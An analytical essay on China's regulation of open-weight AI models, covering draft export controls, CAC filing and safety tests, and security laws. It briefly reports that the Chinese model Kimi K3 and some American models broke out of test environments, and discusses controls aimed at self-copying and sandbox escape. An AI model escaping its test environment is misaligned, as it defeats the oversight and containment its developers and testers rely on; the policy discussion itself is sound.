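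A Chinese model could also be the first to show a danger. Webster concedes that AI development is not a single race towards a clear destination, and a country that is behind overall can lead in a particular ability. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone could download, broke out of a test environment at the British government's AI Security Institute, according to Ding and Anderson. American models did similar things that summer, so K3 did not reveal a new kind of danger.

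Beijing would learn least from the United States about the effects of publishing a dangerous model's weights. American companies keep their strongest models closed, and when Anthropic became worried about Mythos, it could limit who used it. Chinese officials can learn from that case what such a model can do, but not what happens when criminals have the weights, because no American company has published them. Chinese companies do publish their best models, so that harm would probably come from a Chinese release first.

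## The view that Beijing would restrict weights mainly to keep a technological advantage

Some analysts expect Beijing to restrict open weights once they become valuable to China's rivals, whether or not the models endanger anyone. They think China favored openness in the past because it was behind. American companies gained little from downloading models weaker than their own, while Chinese companies gained users and a reputation. When a Chinese model takes the lead, as Kimi K3 did in front-end coding, publishing its weights gives competitors something they don't already have.

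ChinaTalk points out that open weights reveal a model's architecture, and with it much of the developer's intellectual property, whereas users of a closed American model never see its structure. A rival could copy the design, train the model further and sell access to it. But without the training data and code, the rival would still have to work out how to build the next model.

### Two readings of the July meetings

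Mark Jamison made the argument most plainly in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (2026), which the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a week after Reuters reported the commerce ministry's talks with AI companies. He said that a country with a technological lead can either restrict access to the technology or spread it until others depend on it, and that China appeared to be choosing restriction. He thinks this is a mistake, because a widely used model attracts feedback, complementary software and expertise that help its developer stay ahead.

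His criticism also weakens his prediction. If a country keeps its lead by spreading its models, a government that cares only about the lead has good reason to leave them open. Part of this argument is weaker for open weights, because a developer learns less from people who run a model on their own machines than from customers of its API. But software and skills still build up around a downloaded model. A government that wants an advantage could reasonably release weights or restrict them, and might well do both, publishing the models it wants others to build on and keeping back the ones it wants to use or sell itself.

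Jason Hsu, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, is more categorical. In *China's AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic* (2026), he writes that China's generosity with its models "was always temporary". He bases this on the same reported meetings.

Jack Burnham instead saw those meetings as a sign of growing concern about what Chinese models could do in cyberattacks. He was writing in *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington institute. All three men were advising the American government, and each man's interpretation fits his advice. Jamison wants American AI exported freely, Hsu wants American open-weight models, and Burnham wants to keep chipmaking equipment from a rival whose models are becoming dangerous.

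In Burnham's account, the ministry reportedly also discussed tougher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models, which means training other models to imitate their outputs. This fits Jamison's reading better than Burnham's, because although distillation can spread a dangerous ability, developers usually complain about it as theft, as American laboratories have done about Chinese companies.

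### What the October list suggests

The draft export controls of October 2026 are better evidence than reports of private meetings, because the ministry had to name the technologies it wanted to control. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, said the draft signalled a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors discussed the whole list in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. He called the proposal "more than routine maintenance" and said it covered industries "where China holds a growing edge".

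The solar entries support him. The ministry proposed restricting engineering technology for polysilicon plants whose production lines can each make at least 30,000 tonnes a year. One reason it gave was national security, since solar technology is used in spacecraft, defence and unmanned equipment. That may justify controls on some advanced cells, but it hardly explains a rule about the size of a polysilicon line. *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, offers a more convincing explanation. It says Chinese companies once exported solar technology and production lines, and so helped create their own competitors. It approves of the new list as a way to guard the "family assets" (護家底).

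The commentary in HK01, which is not an official outlet, says the controls target transfers of whole technology platforms and their ownership. It does not call for an end to open weights, and it treats the exemption for technology already in the public domain as proof that China will stay open.

The history of the export catalogue also fits this view. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a set of dependencies that China could use against other countries, and notes that recent additions mostly concerned the processing of rare earths, magnets and battery materials. According to an analysis carried by Personal Learnings, the catalogue manages civilian technologies and is separate from the dual-use system, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses. The choice of the civilian list is only weak evidence that the ministry was thinking mainly about industry, because officials do not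 always use these systems for their stated purposes. Beijing has used the dual-use system, for example, to retaliate in trade disputes.

Other observers see the draft as a response to Western policies. The Taiwanese outlet UDN, in *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片*, presented it as a counter to American restrictions on AI chips. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia called it a response to Western sovereignty requirements on AI and other technologies, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). The ministry denies that the draft targets any country. The motive matters for a forecast because a government that restricts weights to bargain might lift the restriction in return for chips, while one protecting a lead would keep it.

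### Keeping the ability, or only the option

Charles Li of TeamT5 thinks Beijing increasingly sees its models' cyber capabilities as "strategic assets". On this version of the view, danger and advantage are hard to separate, because a model that finds software flaws is useful to China's own agencies but threatens the country if criminals have it. FDD reports that state-aligned Chinese cybersecurity firms had called on domestic laboratories to build their own "Mythos-class" models. Officials who see cyber capabilities as strategic assets would want developers to keep them in-house and release weaker models. The reduced cyber functions of Tencent's Hy4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro are consistent with that, but a government worried only about public safety would also have welcomed those changes.

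Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Straits Times that Beijing is only showing it can stop the outflow of models, which it could do without halting any release. A report by the state broadcaster, published the evening before her column, fits this reading well. It said that DeepSeek and the developer MiniMax had registered under the ministry's new interim procedure and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Officials had made companies report to them before release, and state media publicized how smoothly the process went.

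Such a power is useful even if officials never use it, because foreign governments that depend on Chinese models have to consider that the next one may be withheld. The ministry also promised easier technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Homeland Security News Wire had already said that an institution able to spread a resource can also ration it. Open weights are hard to ration, though, because if Beijing publishes a file for members, everyone else can get it too. To favour some countries over others, it would have to replace public release with private licences.

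### The ministry's own reasons

The commerce ministry said the AI entries in China's proposed export controls were meant to ensure safety by preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. On non-state attackers, its spokesperson was mainly concerned about AI that can write and alter malicious code by itself. The spokesperson said this might harm China and, in the wording of Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, "the shared security of humanity".

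The ministry's second reason was to encourage open source and cooperation. It said that in most cases automatic licences would let companies export as soon as they filed.

In November the state newspaper Global Times rejected the idea that China was building barriers around its technology. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026) called the revision routine and said that risks came from the uncontrolled spread of cutting-edge technology. Its example was malicious code, the entry easiest to defend on those grounds.

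Parts of the draft support the official explanation. According to Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the cyber entry that the ministry wants to prohibit covers systems that are good at copying themselves and at escaping sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test software. Researchers who worry about humans losing control of AI look for these abilities. Neither makes a product more competitive, so a ministry interested only in China's market lead would have had no reason to list them.

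The promise of automatic licences also counts somewhat against the view that Beijing would restrict weights mainly to keep a technological advantage. A company that publishes weights gives away more of its technology than one that licenses them to a single foreign customer, so a government determined to keep its best models to itself would make publication harder. The government could still withhold an automatic licence from a particular model, but the ministry has said it intends to make publication easier.

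Another part of the ministry's explanation suggests that the aim is to keep an advantage. In the full text of its answers, which ITHome also published, the ministry promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. By then there is no lead left to protect, but an old method for making a pathogen more dangerous would still be a threat. For cyberattacks, however, the rule also makes sense on safety grounds, because withholding an older model protects nobody if attackers everywhere can already download a better one. DeepSeek's release policy compares each model with the best open one for the same reason.

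A single clause can serve both aims. Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), a Beijing law firm, describes the conditions under which a model trained on a very small share of "important data", a legal category of sensitive information, would fall outside the entry on such models. The model must not reproduce the data in its answers, which protects secrets. Using the data must also not have substantially improved core research and development capability in the field concerned, which seems much more like a way to protect an industrial lead.

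### Why official language does not settle it

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so official statements seldom show which motive is at work. On the day the ministry published its draft, Premier Li Qiang led a cabinet meeting that discussed AI. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国常会：加强风险研判评估 守牢AI安全底线*, the meeting called for coordinating development with *anquan* and for holding the bottom line of AI *anquan*. English translators would usually write "security" in the first phrase and often "safety" in the second, but the Chinese text uses the same word in both.

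ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security, and that only strict protection could safeguard China's own core technologies and prevent major risks. An official who accepts this does not have to choose between protecting a technological lead and protecting national security. In Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium discusses three priorities that Beijing is trying to balance: competitive models, security risk and controllability. A ministry seems more likely to weigh priorities like these than to act on a single motive.

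Americans also use "national security" for both purposes, and Chinese commentators are just as suspicious that American warnings about danger are cover for commercial interest. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on American laboratories to pace the development of frontier AI, the state newspaper China Daily dismissed the idea as a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

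What officials control is a better guide than how they describe it, but only where the two motives lead to different decisions.

### Two models that would separate the motives

Suppose a Chinese company trains a very large model that leads the world in translation and office work. The developer has kept hazardous material out of the training data. In careful tests, the model gives no useful help with cyberattacks or weapons and shows no tendency to escape control. A second company takes a small model and trains it further on virology papers and laboratory protocols. It still does badly on general leaderboards, but it is unusually good at helping someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

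A rule designed to protect China's advantage would stop the first model and allow the second, which is the opposite of what a rule designed to protect the public would do. People who want Beijing to prevent catastrophes should therefore not be reassured just because it restricts weights, since even a strict rule may stop the wrong models.

The October draft comes closer to the advantage rule. The first model would need a licence because of its size or rank, though probably an automatic one if the company published the weights. The second would fall below the limits on parameters and training computation. It might still meet the test for world-leading ability, since a place in the global top ten on one narrow measure could be enough, according to ChinaTalk. But this would require a recognised public ranking of models by how well they help with pathogens, and testers have good reason not to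 publish one. The draft's rules on sensitive training data might apply if the developer had used restricted Chinese laboratory records, but not if it had used only published papers.

National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) reports that the ministry proposed to prohibit exports of technology for certain genetic modifications of pathogens and for directed gain-of-function work, in which researchers pass a pathogen through repeated generations to give it new abilities. The ministry said that such technology directly concerns human health and national biosecurity. But it listed the technology as a laboratory method, under biomedicine, and not as an ability of an AI model. A lawyer could argue that weights which teach the method contain the technology, but an official reading the AI entries would find no instruction to check for it.

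### Using one control for another purpose

However, the original purpose of a control arguably matters less once it exists. The ministry now has a registration system, officials to run it and companies used to reporting to it. If leaders came to fear the pathogen model, they would not need to create a new power first. ChinaTalk reports that the ministry can require registration in any further circumstances it specifies, and that the registration form asks about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source release.

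Beijing has used the catalogue, an old list of industrial technologies, for new purposes before. In 2020 it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American assets, which made the list relevant to the sale within months. Officials could similarly add an entry for models that give substantial help with biological weapons.

This reply is convincing about the state's legal power to act, but less convincing about whether officials would know that a model is dangerous. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology falls under the interim registration, and the developer of a small model below every limit has little reason to come forward. A trade official can quickly check a parameter count or a leaderboard, but finding out whether a model helps with pathogens takes specialists and tests. A system built around size and rank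 gives nobody a reason to order those tests.

An export rule also restricts only transfers abroad. Officials could still let a company license the pathogen model to customers inside China, where a malicious user could do just as much harm. A trade control could block the public release of such a model, but only after someone had recognised the danger and persuaded the ministry to treat it as more than a trade matter.

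## Whether filing rules and security reviews reach the publication of weights

No Chinese AI regulation now in force clearly requires a laboratory to get approval before it publishes a model's weights. Officials vet chatbots before public launch, but the rules cover services offered in mainland China, and downloadable weights produce no output until someone runs them. Broader security laws could support an order to withhold a model, but they don't routinely require developers to show officials a model before release, so officials would have to learn of the danger some other way.

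### Services rather than files

The main regulation is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (English text from AGORA, 2023), which the CAC and six other authorities issued in July 2023. Article 2 limits the rules to the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public" in the mainland. It exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the mainland public.

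The drafting history supports the same conclusion. The CAC's draft of April 2023 covered anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI products to serve the Chinese public, but the final version dropped "develops", as PwC's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) notes. The law firm Han Kun (2023) found the final text more tolerant of immature services and more concerned with encouraging innovation. Even the draft covered development only in connection with a public service, but the officials who revised it evidently wanted to give developers more freedom.

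Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice that covers almost any chatbot or image generator open to the public. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says the article ensures formal reviews before release. That is true for a public chatbot, but the article does not apply to a developer that publishes weights without offering a service to the public.

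An official who wanted to bring weights under these rules could cite Article 22, which defines a provider as anyone who offers generative AI services through programmable interfaces "and other means". That phrase is vague enough that it might cover publishing weights. But a provider must still offer a service, and people who download weights generate the content themselves, on their own machines.

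The better argument comes from the 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", an official term that largely overlaps with generative AI. These rules also require registration and a security assessment from companies that give technical support to someone else's service. Baidu, for example, registered its ERNIE model once as a service provider, for its public app, and again as a technical supporter, for its business clients. Technical support for generative AI accounts for a fifth of the registrations analysed in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026). An official could argue that a laboratory gives technical support to every Chinese company that builds on its published weights. But registration would come too late to stop a release, because Article 24 of the algorithm rules, whose requirements the deep synthesis rules largely repeat, gives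 a provider ten working days after launch to register.

### One filing, from application to approval

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by Bit Wise, draws on official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024 to reconstruct the process a Chinese laboratory follows before opening a chatbot to the public. The laboratory first registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality. If the product is public-facing, the laboratory then goes through a second, much harder procedure that lawyers call large-model filing. Regulators developed this procedure in practice before it was written into formal rules.

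The company applies through the CAC's office in its province. It submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates test accounts so that officials can try the model before launch.

Provincial officials, or outside agencies working for the CAC, then question the model. If they don't like the answers, the company adjusts the model and submits it again. No company formally fails, but some keep resubmitting for a long time. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices run the tests or only forward the documents to the central CAC. The process typically takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*. The cost can reach tens of thousands of yuan, which ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* considers trivial for a major laboratory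 but not for a student start-up.

Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Zhang wrote that lawyers saw many companies merely registering their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan thought that regulators had turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Bit Wise presented evidence for Sheehan's reading, at least for chatbots open to the public. Officials can therefore keep a model off the domestic consumer market without banning it. But these rules do not stop the laboratory from uploading the weights on the day it applies, while the chatbot awaits acceptance.

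The Cyberspace Administration of China also has far more filings to deal with than it had in 2024. Its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) lists 133 new filings in September and October, for a total of 1,245 by the end of October. The total in August 2024 was 190, and even then a lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling to keep up and considering reserving the full procedure for high-risk models.

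A new model does not necessarily get its own entry in the register. ChinaTalk notes that DeepSeek V3 and R1 both come under a single "DeepSeek" entry, and that the register rarely shows new versions. Officials may have examined some of these upgrades privately. But a laboratory with an approved chatbot could publish a much more capable successor without any change to the public register.

Still, filing gives the CAC leverage over companies that want a Chinese market. Article 19 of the Interim Measures obliges providers to explain their models, training data and algorithms to inspectors and to give them technical help. Developers that want Chinese businesses to build on their models also have a commercial reason to file, because an application that draws directly on a filed model needs only a lighter registration with the local cyberspace office. By the end of October, 955 applications had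 completed this registration.

### What the tests measure

The tests follow a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) is a full English translation of it. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, but companies have little choice but to follow it if they want their filing accepted, and *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers* calls it a de facto compliance benchmark. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax helped draft it.

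The standard lists 31 risks in five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to "core socialist values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography | 8 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property | 5 | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights, including health, reputation and privacy | 7 | 20 |
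| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 20 |

None of the 31 is the ability to carry out cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, or escape human control. A tester could put a question about nerve agents under terrorism, or one about poisons under physical health, but would be checking whether the answer contained forbidden content. Judging the danger would take specialists who could tell how much the answer helped someone trying to make the weapon. A model could also find a serious flaw in an operating system without producing any forbidden content.

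The pass mark makes this worse. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks, and the full question bank must hold at least 2,000 questions. If testers asked all the questions in a 2,000-question bank, 50 of them on terrorism, a model that gave forbidden answers to all 50 would lose only 2.5 percentage points. The test may be adequate for measuring how often a chatbot gives answers that embarrass the Party, but it is poorly suited to finding a rare and very dangerous ability.

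The rest of the standard has the same priorities. It requires a bank of at least 500 questions that the model must refuse, and another 500 that it must answer, on subjects including China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs. Testers must also check at least 4,000 items of each type of training data by hand, and 96% of them must be acceptable. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) describes information control as a core design requirement of Chinese AI governance, and the standard supports that description.

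The 90% rule would be useful for judging open weights in one respect: it applies to the model's output before the company filters it, which is closer to what a downloader gets. Officials cannot use it to judge how the model behaves after a downloader has trained it further.

The standard does include rules for models that run on a user's own device, and the CAC's latest batch of filings included three such services for phones. The company must activate the service through official channels, update its keyword lists and send out security patches, so it has to stay in contact with the device. A developer who publishes only the weights can't do any of this for copies on other people's machines.

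### A laboratory that only uploads

The Interim Measures would not apply to a Hangzhou laboratory that trains a model on public data and uploads the weights to Hugging Face but runs no chatbot or API in China, because Article 2 exempts development without a domestic public service. The algorithm filing rules would not apply for much the same reason, and ChinaTalk says that overseas operations are outside the registry system.

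Article 20 of the Interim Measures covers foreign services that break Chinese rules. If an American company built a chatbot on the model and people in China could reach it, the CAC could have access to the chatbot blocked, but the weights would remain available everywhere else.

Ethics review might apply, since it covers research as well as services. Ten government departments issued a trial guideline on it in 2026. According to People's Daily's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), reviewers should consider whether a system is controllable, how its developers chose the training data and whether the design is reasonable. A strict reviewer could object to a model that was good at designing toxins. But the review concerns how people develop AI and is not a permit for publishing weights.

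The commerce ministry's draft export controls are much better suited to governing the publication of weights, because they treat weights as technology that can leave the country, according to The Straits Times.

With small changes to the example, the filing rules would apply to services that use the model, though never to the weights themselves. If the laboratory added a demonstration page for users in China, it would have to file that service. If a company in Shanghai downloaded the weights and built a public chatbot on them, that company would have to file. If the laboratory uploaded the weights to a Chinese platform instead of Hugging Face, an official would have a somewhat better argument for requiring a filing, since the mainland public would be the obvious audience, but the laboratory would still be distributing weights rather than providing a service.

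Few leading developers are in this imaginary laboratory's position. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all serve users in China and need the CAC's goodwill, so officials can pressure them informally even where no filing rule covers the upload.

### What the general security laws allow

As Webster writes in Transpacifica, the state could limit open releases. It could do so even without a rule written for AI, but it would have to rely on broad security laws, some of which suit the purpose much better than others.

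The most promising legal basis for a review is the National Security Law of 2015, which covers technologies, and network products and services, that affect or may affect national security. A model that could help criminals shut down a power grid would easily qualify. The CAC also has a working review procedure under its Cybersecurity Review Measures. Member agencies can propose a review on their own initiative, and the review office can open one if the Party's top cyberspace body approves. The company must take steps to limit the risk during the review.

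The CAC used this power quickly in July 2021, when it opened a review of the ride-hailing company Didi days after Didi's shares began trading in New York, and stopped it from registering new users during the review. The case is not a precedent for publishing weights, because Didi was running a service and held a lot of personal data. But an order to hold back a model during a review would be a modest extension of the same power.

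Cheung and Wang, citing Reuters, report that at the commerce ministry's meetings in the summer of 2026 officials suggested another use of the National Security Law, which was to punish anyone who leaked or stole AI technology. This would help against an employee who sold a company's weights. But a company that publishes its own model has not stolen anything, and officials could hardly call the release a leak unless they had already told the company to keep the model secret.

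Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026, matters mostly as a foundation for later regulation, which could cover the publication of weights. The passage quoted in *Boiling the Frog* (2026) directs the state to "strengthen risk monitoring and assessment and security regulation". This is an instruction to government, and companies have no new duty under it until an agency writes a rule. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) says the amendment requires AI ethics standards, risk monitoring and safety assessments, which is a stronger claim than the quoted passage supports.

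An older provision of the same law could already apply to some models. It forbids supplying programs or tools made specifically for breaking into networks or stealing data. A model fine-tuned for hacking might well come under this ban. A general coding model probably would not, even if it were better at hacking, because its developer made it for other purposes. The amendment also raised the penalties for cybersecurity violations, as Wang notes, so a company would take a threat of enforcement more seriously.

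The Data Security Law of 2021 defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, which would include weights. The law allows a national security review of data handling, and the resulting decision is final. The case for applying it would be strongest for a model trained on "important data" that someone could extract from the weights, and weaker for a model that had learned dangerous biology from published papers. The regulations that implement the law do not help much here, since they do not "classify or approve AI models as such", according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026).

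State secrets law would completely ban the release of weights classified as secret, because nobody may post a state secret online. The law covers secrets in science and technology, and it would suit a model built for the military or trained on classified files. It would be awkward to apply to a commercial model, because the authorities would have to classify something that a private company had made largely from public text, and the company could then hardly sell access to it through an API.

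There is no public record of Chinese authorities using any of these four laws to stop an open-weight release. This is only moderate evidence that they have not done so, since security agencies don't publish all their decisions. A company planning a release also has no published case to show it what is allowed.

### Guidance, standards and a future law

The Governance Framework of September 2025 lists the dangers that the filing tests leave out, but it is not binding. Sheehan and Singer describe its scheme for grading AI risks by a system's intelligence, the nature of its application and the scale of its use. Ten days after the framework appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the scheme into a formal standard. The three factors do not include whether the weights are public, although this determines whether anyone can correct a mistake.

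The framework's main proposed remedy for extreme situations, "circuit breakers and one-click control," is also poorly suited to open weights. A company can install these controls on its own servers, but it cannot make someone who runs a downloaded copy keep them.

The rules for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, have gone further. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. They required developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, said on 1 September that particular vigilance was needed against frontier models that escape test environments and attack outside systems.

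China is also drafting a national standard for agents that, unlike the standard behind the filing tests, would be legally binding. It could make tests for loss of control routine. According to *Boiling the Frog*, its title refers to the "application" of agents. If the final text keeps to that scope, the standard would probably apply to whoever builds and runs the agent and might not cover the laboratory that published the underlying weights.

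The NDRC's plans are broader and less definite. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, promised safety standards and ethical norms covering AI's whole life cycle, according to National Business Daily's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026). He also said China would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the next day that the country still had no national law devoted to AI.

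The phrase "life cycle" matters for open weights because a rule that began with training would apply before any service existed. A laboratory could not avoid it by offering only a download. But officials could use the standards to stop the release of a dangerous model only if the standards were mandatory or a binding regulation referred to them, and if they covered dangerous abilities as well as forbidden content. Wang did not commit to either condition. He spoke of transition periods, lower compliance costs and "regulatory sandboxes" in which companies could experiment, which suggests that the NDRC does not have a strict licensing system in mind.

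Wang said the government would push developers to disclose safety risks promptly and to report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. This smaller proposal may be his most useful. If it became a legal duty and covered what companies found in their own tests before release, officials could learn of a dangerous model in time to use their existing review powers.

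## The draft export controls on model weights

Export rules come closer than filing rules to covering the publication of weights, because they apply to technology that leaves China rather than to services inside it. Since 16 October 2026, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry, MOFCOM, before exporting certain AI technologies. The ministry also proposes to require licences for some of these technologies and ban the export of others, which could give officials a legal way to stop a release. But it has promised to make open-source exports easy and has not yet explained what that promise covers.

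### How the export catalogue works

China first issued its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export in 2001. Exporters may not export technologies the catalogue lists as prohibited, and they need a licence for those it lists as restricted. They can freely export any technology not in the catalogue and only have to register the contract. MOFCOM explained these three categories when it revised the catalogue in July 2025, in answers republished by the solar-industry site Solarbe.

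Exporters of unrestricted technologies have 60 days to register a contract after it takes effect, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). A laboratory that uploaded weights had no foreign customer or signed contract, so it had little reason to contact the ministry.

Most of the catalogue concerns industrial processes. The July 2025 revision added methods for making battery cathode materials and deleted an entry on traditional Chinese building techniques. China added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, during the dispute over TikTok's American assets. One new entry restricted the export of technology that recommends content by analysing users' data, and this technology accounted for much of TikTok's value. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, then needed Beijing's permission to include the recommendation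 algorithm in a sale.

Officials can therefore add an entry quickly when they have a particular deal in mind. But a corporate sale is much easier to hold up than an upload, because negotiations take months and the buyer's lawyers will want to see the export licence before their client pays. A laboratory can publish weights in an afternoon, and the hosting platform has no reason to ask for a Chinese export licence.

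### From the July talks to the October draft

The ministry was already considering limits on AI models in the summer of 2026. In July, Reuters reported that the ministry had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about curbing foreign access, possibly by barring public release.

A ban on publishing weights would have affected the three companies differently. It would have badly hurt Z.ai, which depends on open release to attract users, but hardly affected ByteDance, which keeps its main models closed. Alibaba releases some models openly and keeps others closed.

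The ministry said it had consulted research institutes, industry bodies and the main companies before publishing its draft in October, according to answers reproduced by ITHome. It did not say whether the July meetings were part of that consultation. If they were, the outcome favoured supporters of open weights, since the ministry went from discussing a bar on public release to offering automatic licences for it. It still proposed a complete ban on exporting a few AI technologies.

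### What the draft would control

MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology jointly issued the draft as Announcement No. 48. Of its 23 AI entries, 6 would prohibit exports and 17 would require licences, by Jincheng Tongda & Neal's count. The following entries, as described in the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), matter most for the release of a model.

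| Technology | Proposed treatment | What brings a model or system under the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Core technology of leading large models, including weights | Licence | 10^26 operations of training compute, 2 trillion parameters or a global top-ten rank |
| Large models trained on "important data" and offered as services | Licence | Use of the data in training, with exceptions |
| Large models trained on "core data" and offered as services | Prohibited | Use of the data in training |
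| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Licence | Results on specified benchmarks |
| AI-driven generation and alteration of malicious code | Prohibited | Specified performance, and the ability to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems |
| AI agents | Licence, or prohibited in highly sensitive settings | Performance in planning, using tools and working with other agents |

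Other AI entries cover chip design, computing clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator cards, voice recognition, translation and the detection of AI-generated media.

Besides finished weights, the first entry's definition of core technology includes key checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), source code, architecture design, and methods for improving training or speeding up the finished model. A developer could therefore need a licence to send its training code to a foreign partner, even if it kept the weights in China.

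Press and law-firm accounts disagree about how the tests in this entry combine. The Straits Times reported that the ministry would restrict models that were trained on important data *and* have at least 2 trillion parameters, or rank in the world's top ten. If that were right, a company could avoid the size test by training only on public text.

The law firms are right. The tests are in an annex to the announcement, and ChinaTalk, which went through the annex in Chinese, found that a model is covered if it passes any one of the three thresholds for compute, size and rank. Greenberg Traurig agrees, and the Beijing firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal calls them alternative conditions (替代性判断条件). Jincheng Tongda & Neal also notes that the exceptions for important data do not exempt a model from the entry on core technology. Important data and core technology are therefore separate entries, which the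 newspaper seems to have treated as one. A model with 2 trillion parameters would need a licence whatever data its developer trained it on.

### The three tests for weights

The compute threshold of 10^26 operations has an American origin. President Biden used it in his 2023 executive order on AI, and California's SB 53 uses it too. ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model that had reached it by 20 October 2026. The largest had used roughly 2×10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI.

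The parameter threshold affects more Chinese models. Epoch AI counts four above 2 trillion: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Chinese laboratories short of chips build very large models that use only a small share of their parameters for each token, so their parameter counts are high relative to the computation they need. The name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, for example, indicates 2.4 trillion parameters with 95 billion active at a time. Alibaba would have to train such a model on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

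A laboratory could avoid the rule by keeping its model just under 2 trillion parameters. But it would give up a lot of capability if larger models proved much better. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

The rank test is much less precise. A model meets it by ranking in the global top ten in public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations or large industrial platforms. According to ChinaTalk, the measures that count include overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide call volume, safety performance and training efficiency. A cheap model of middling ability could therefore qualify because many people use it. A model could also come under export control for being among the ten safest in the world, which is very unlikely to have been the intention.

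A more serious weakness for a first release is that the test uses a model's rank at the time of export, and a model that nobody outside the company has used has no public rank. If the developer uploads the weights on the day it announces the model, there is no rank to test. The model may lead every leaderboard a few weeks later, but by then its weights are in the public domain and outside the controls. The rank test works better when a company offers a model through its API first and publishes the weights later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

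### Sensitive data and cyberattacks

The two data entries reflect categories in Chinese data law. Important data is information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if leaked. Core data is a smaller, more sensitive class. The entries concern models "provided as services" after training on such data, so officials would have to decide whether a company that only uploads weights is providing a service. Jincheng Tongda & Neal do not think the data itself has to leave China for the entries to apply, and they give the example of a company that trains a model on important data in China and then sends the weights abroad.

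The draft has two exceptions for important data. One applies if anyone can lawfully obtain the data in public. The other is the exception described earlier for a very small share of such data, which the draft sets at 0.1%. This exception also requires security measures, in addition to the conditions on reproducing the data and improving research. In a training set of 40 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be 40 billion tokens, several times the length of English Wikipedia, so the other conditions would have to provide most of the protection.

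The cyber entries matter most for a dangerous model, and their rules differ sharply for closely related abilities. Exporting AI that finds vulnerabilities would be allowed with a licence, presumably because defenders need to find them too. Exporting AI that generates malicious code and changes it to escape detection would be banned. The same ban would cover systems that are good at copying themselves and escaping from test environments.

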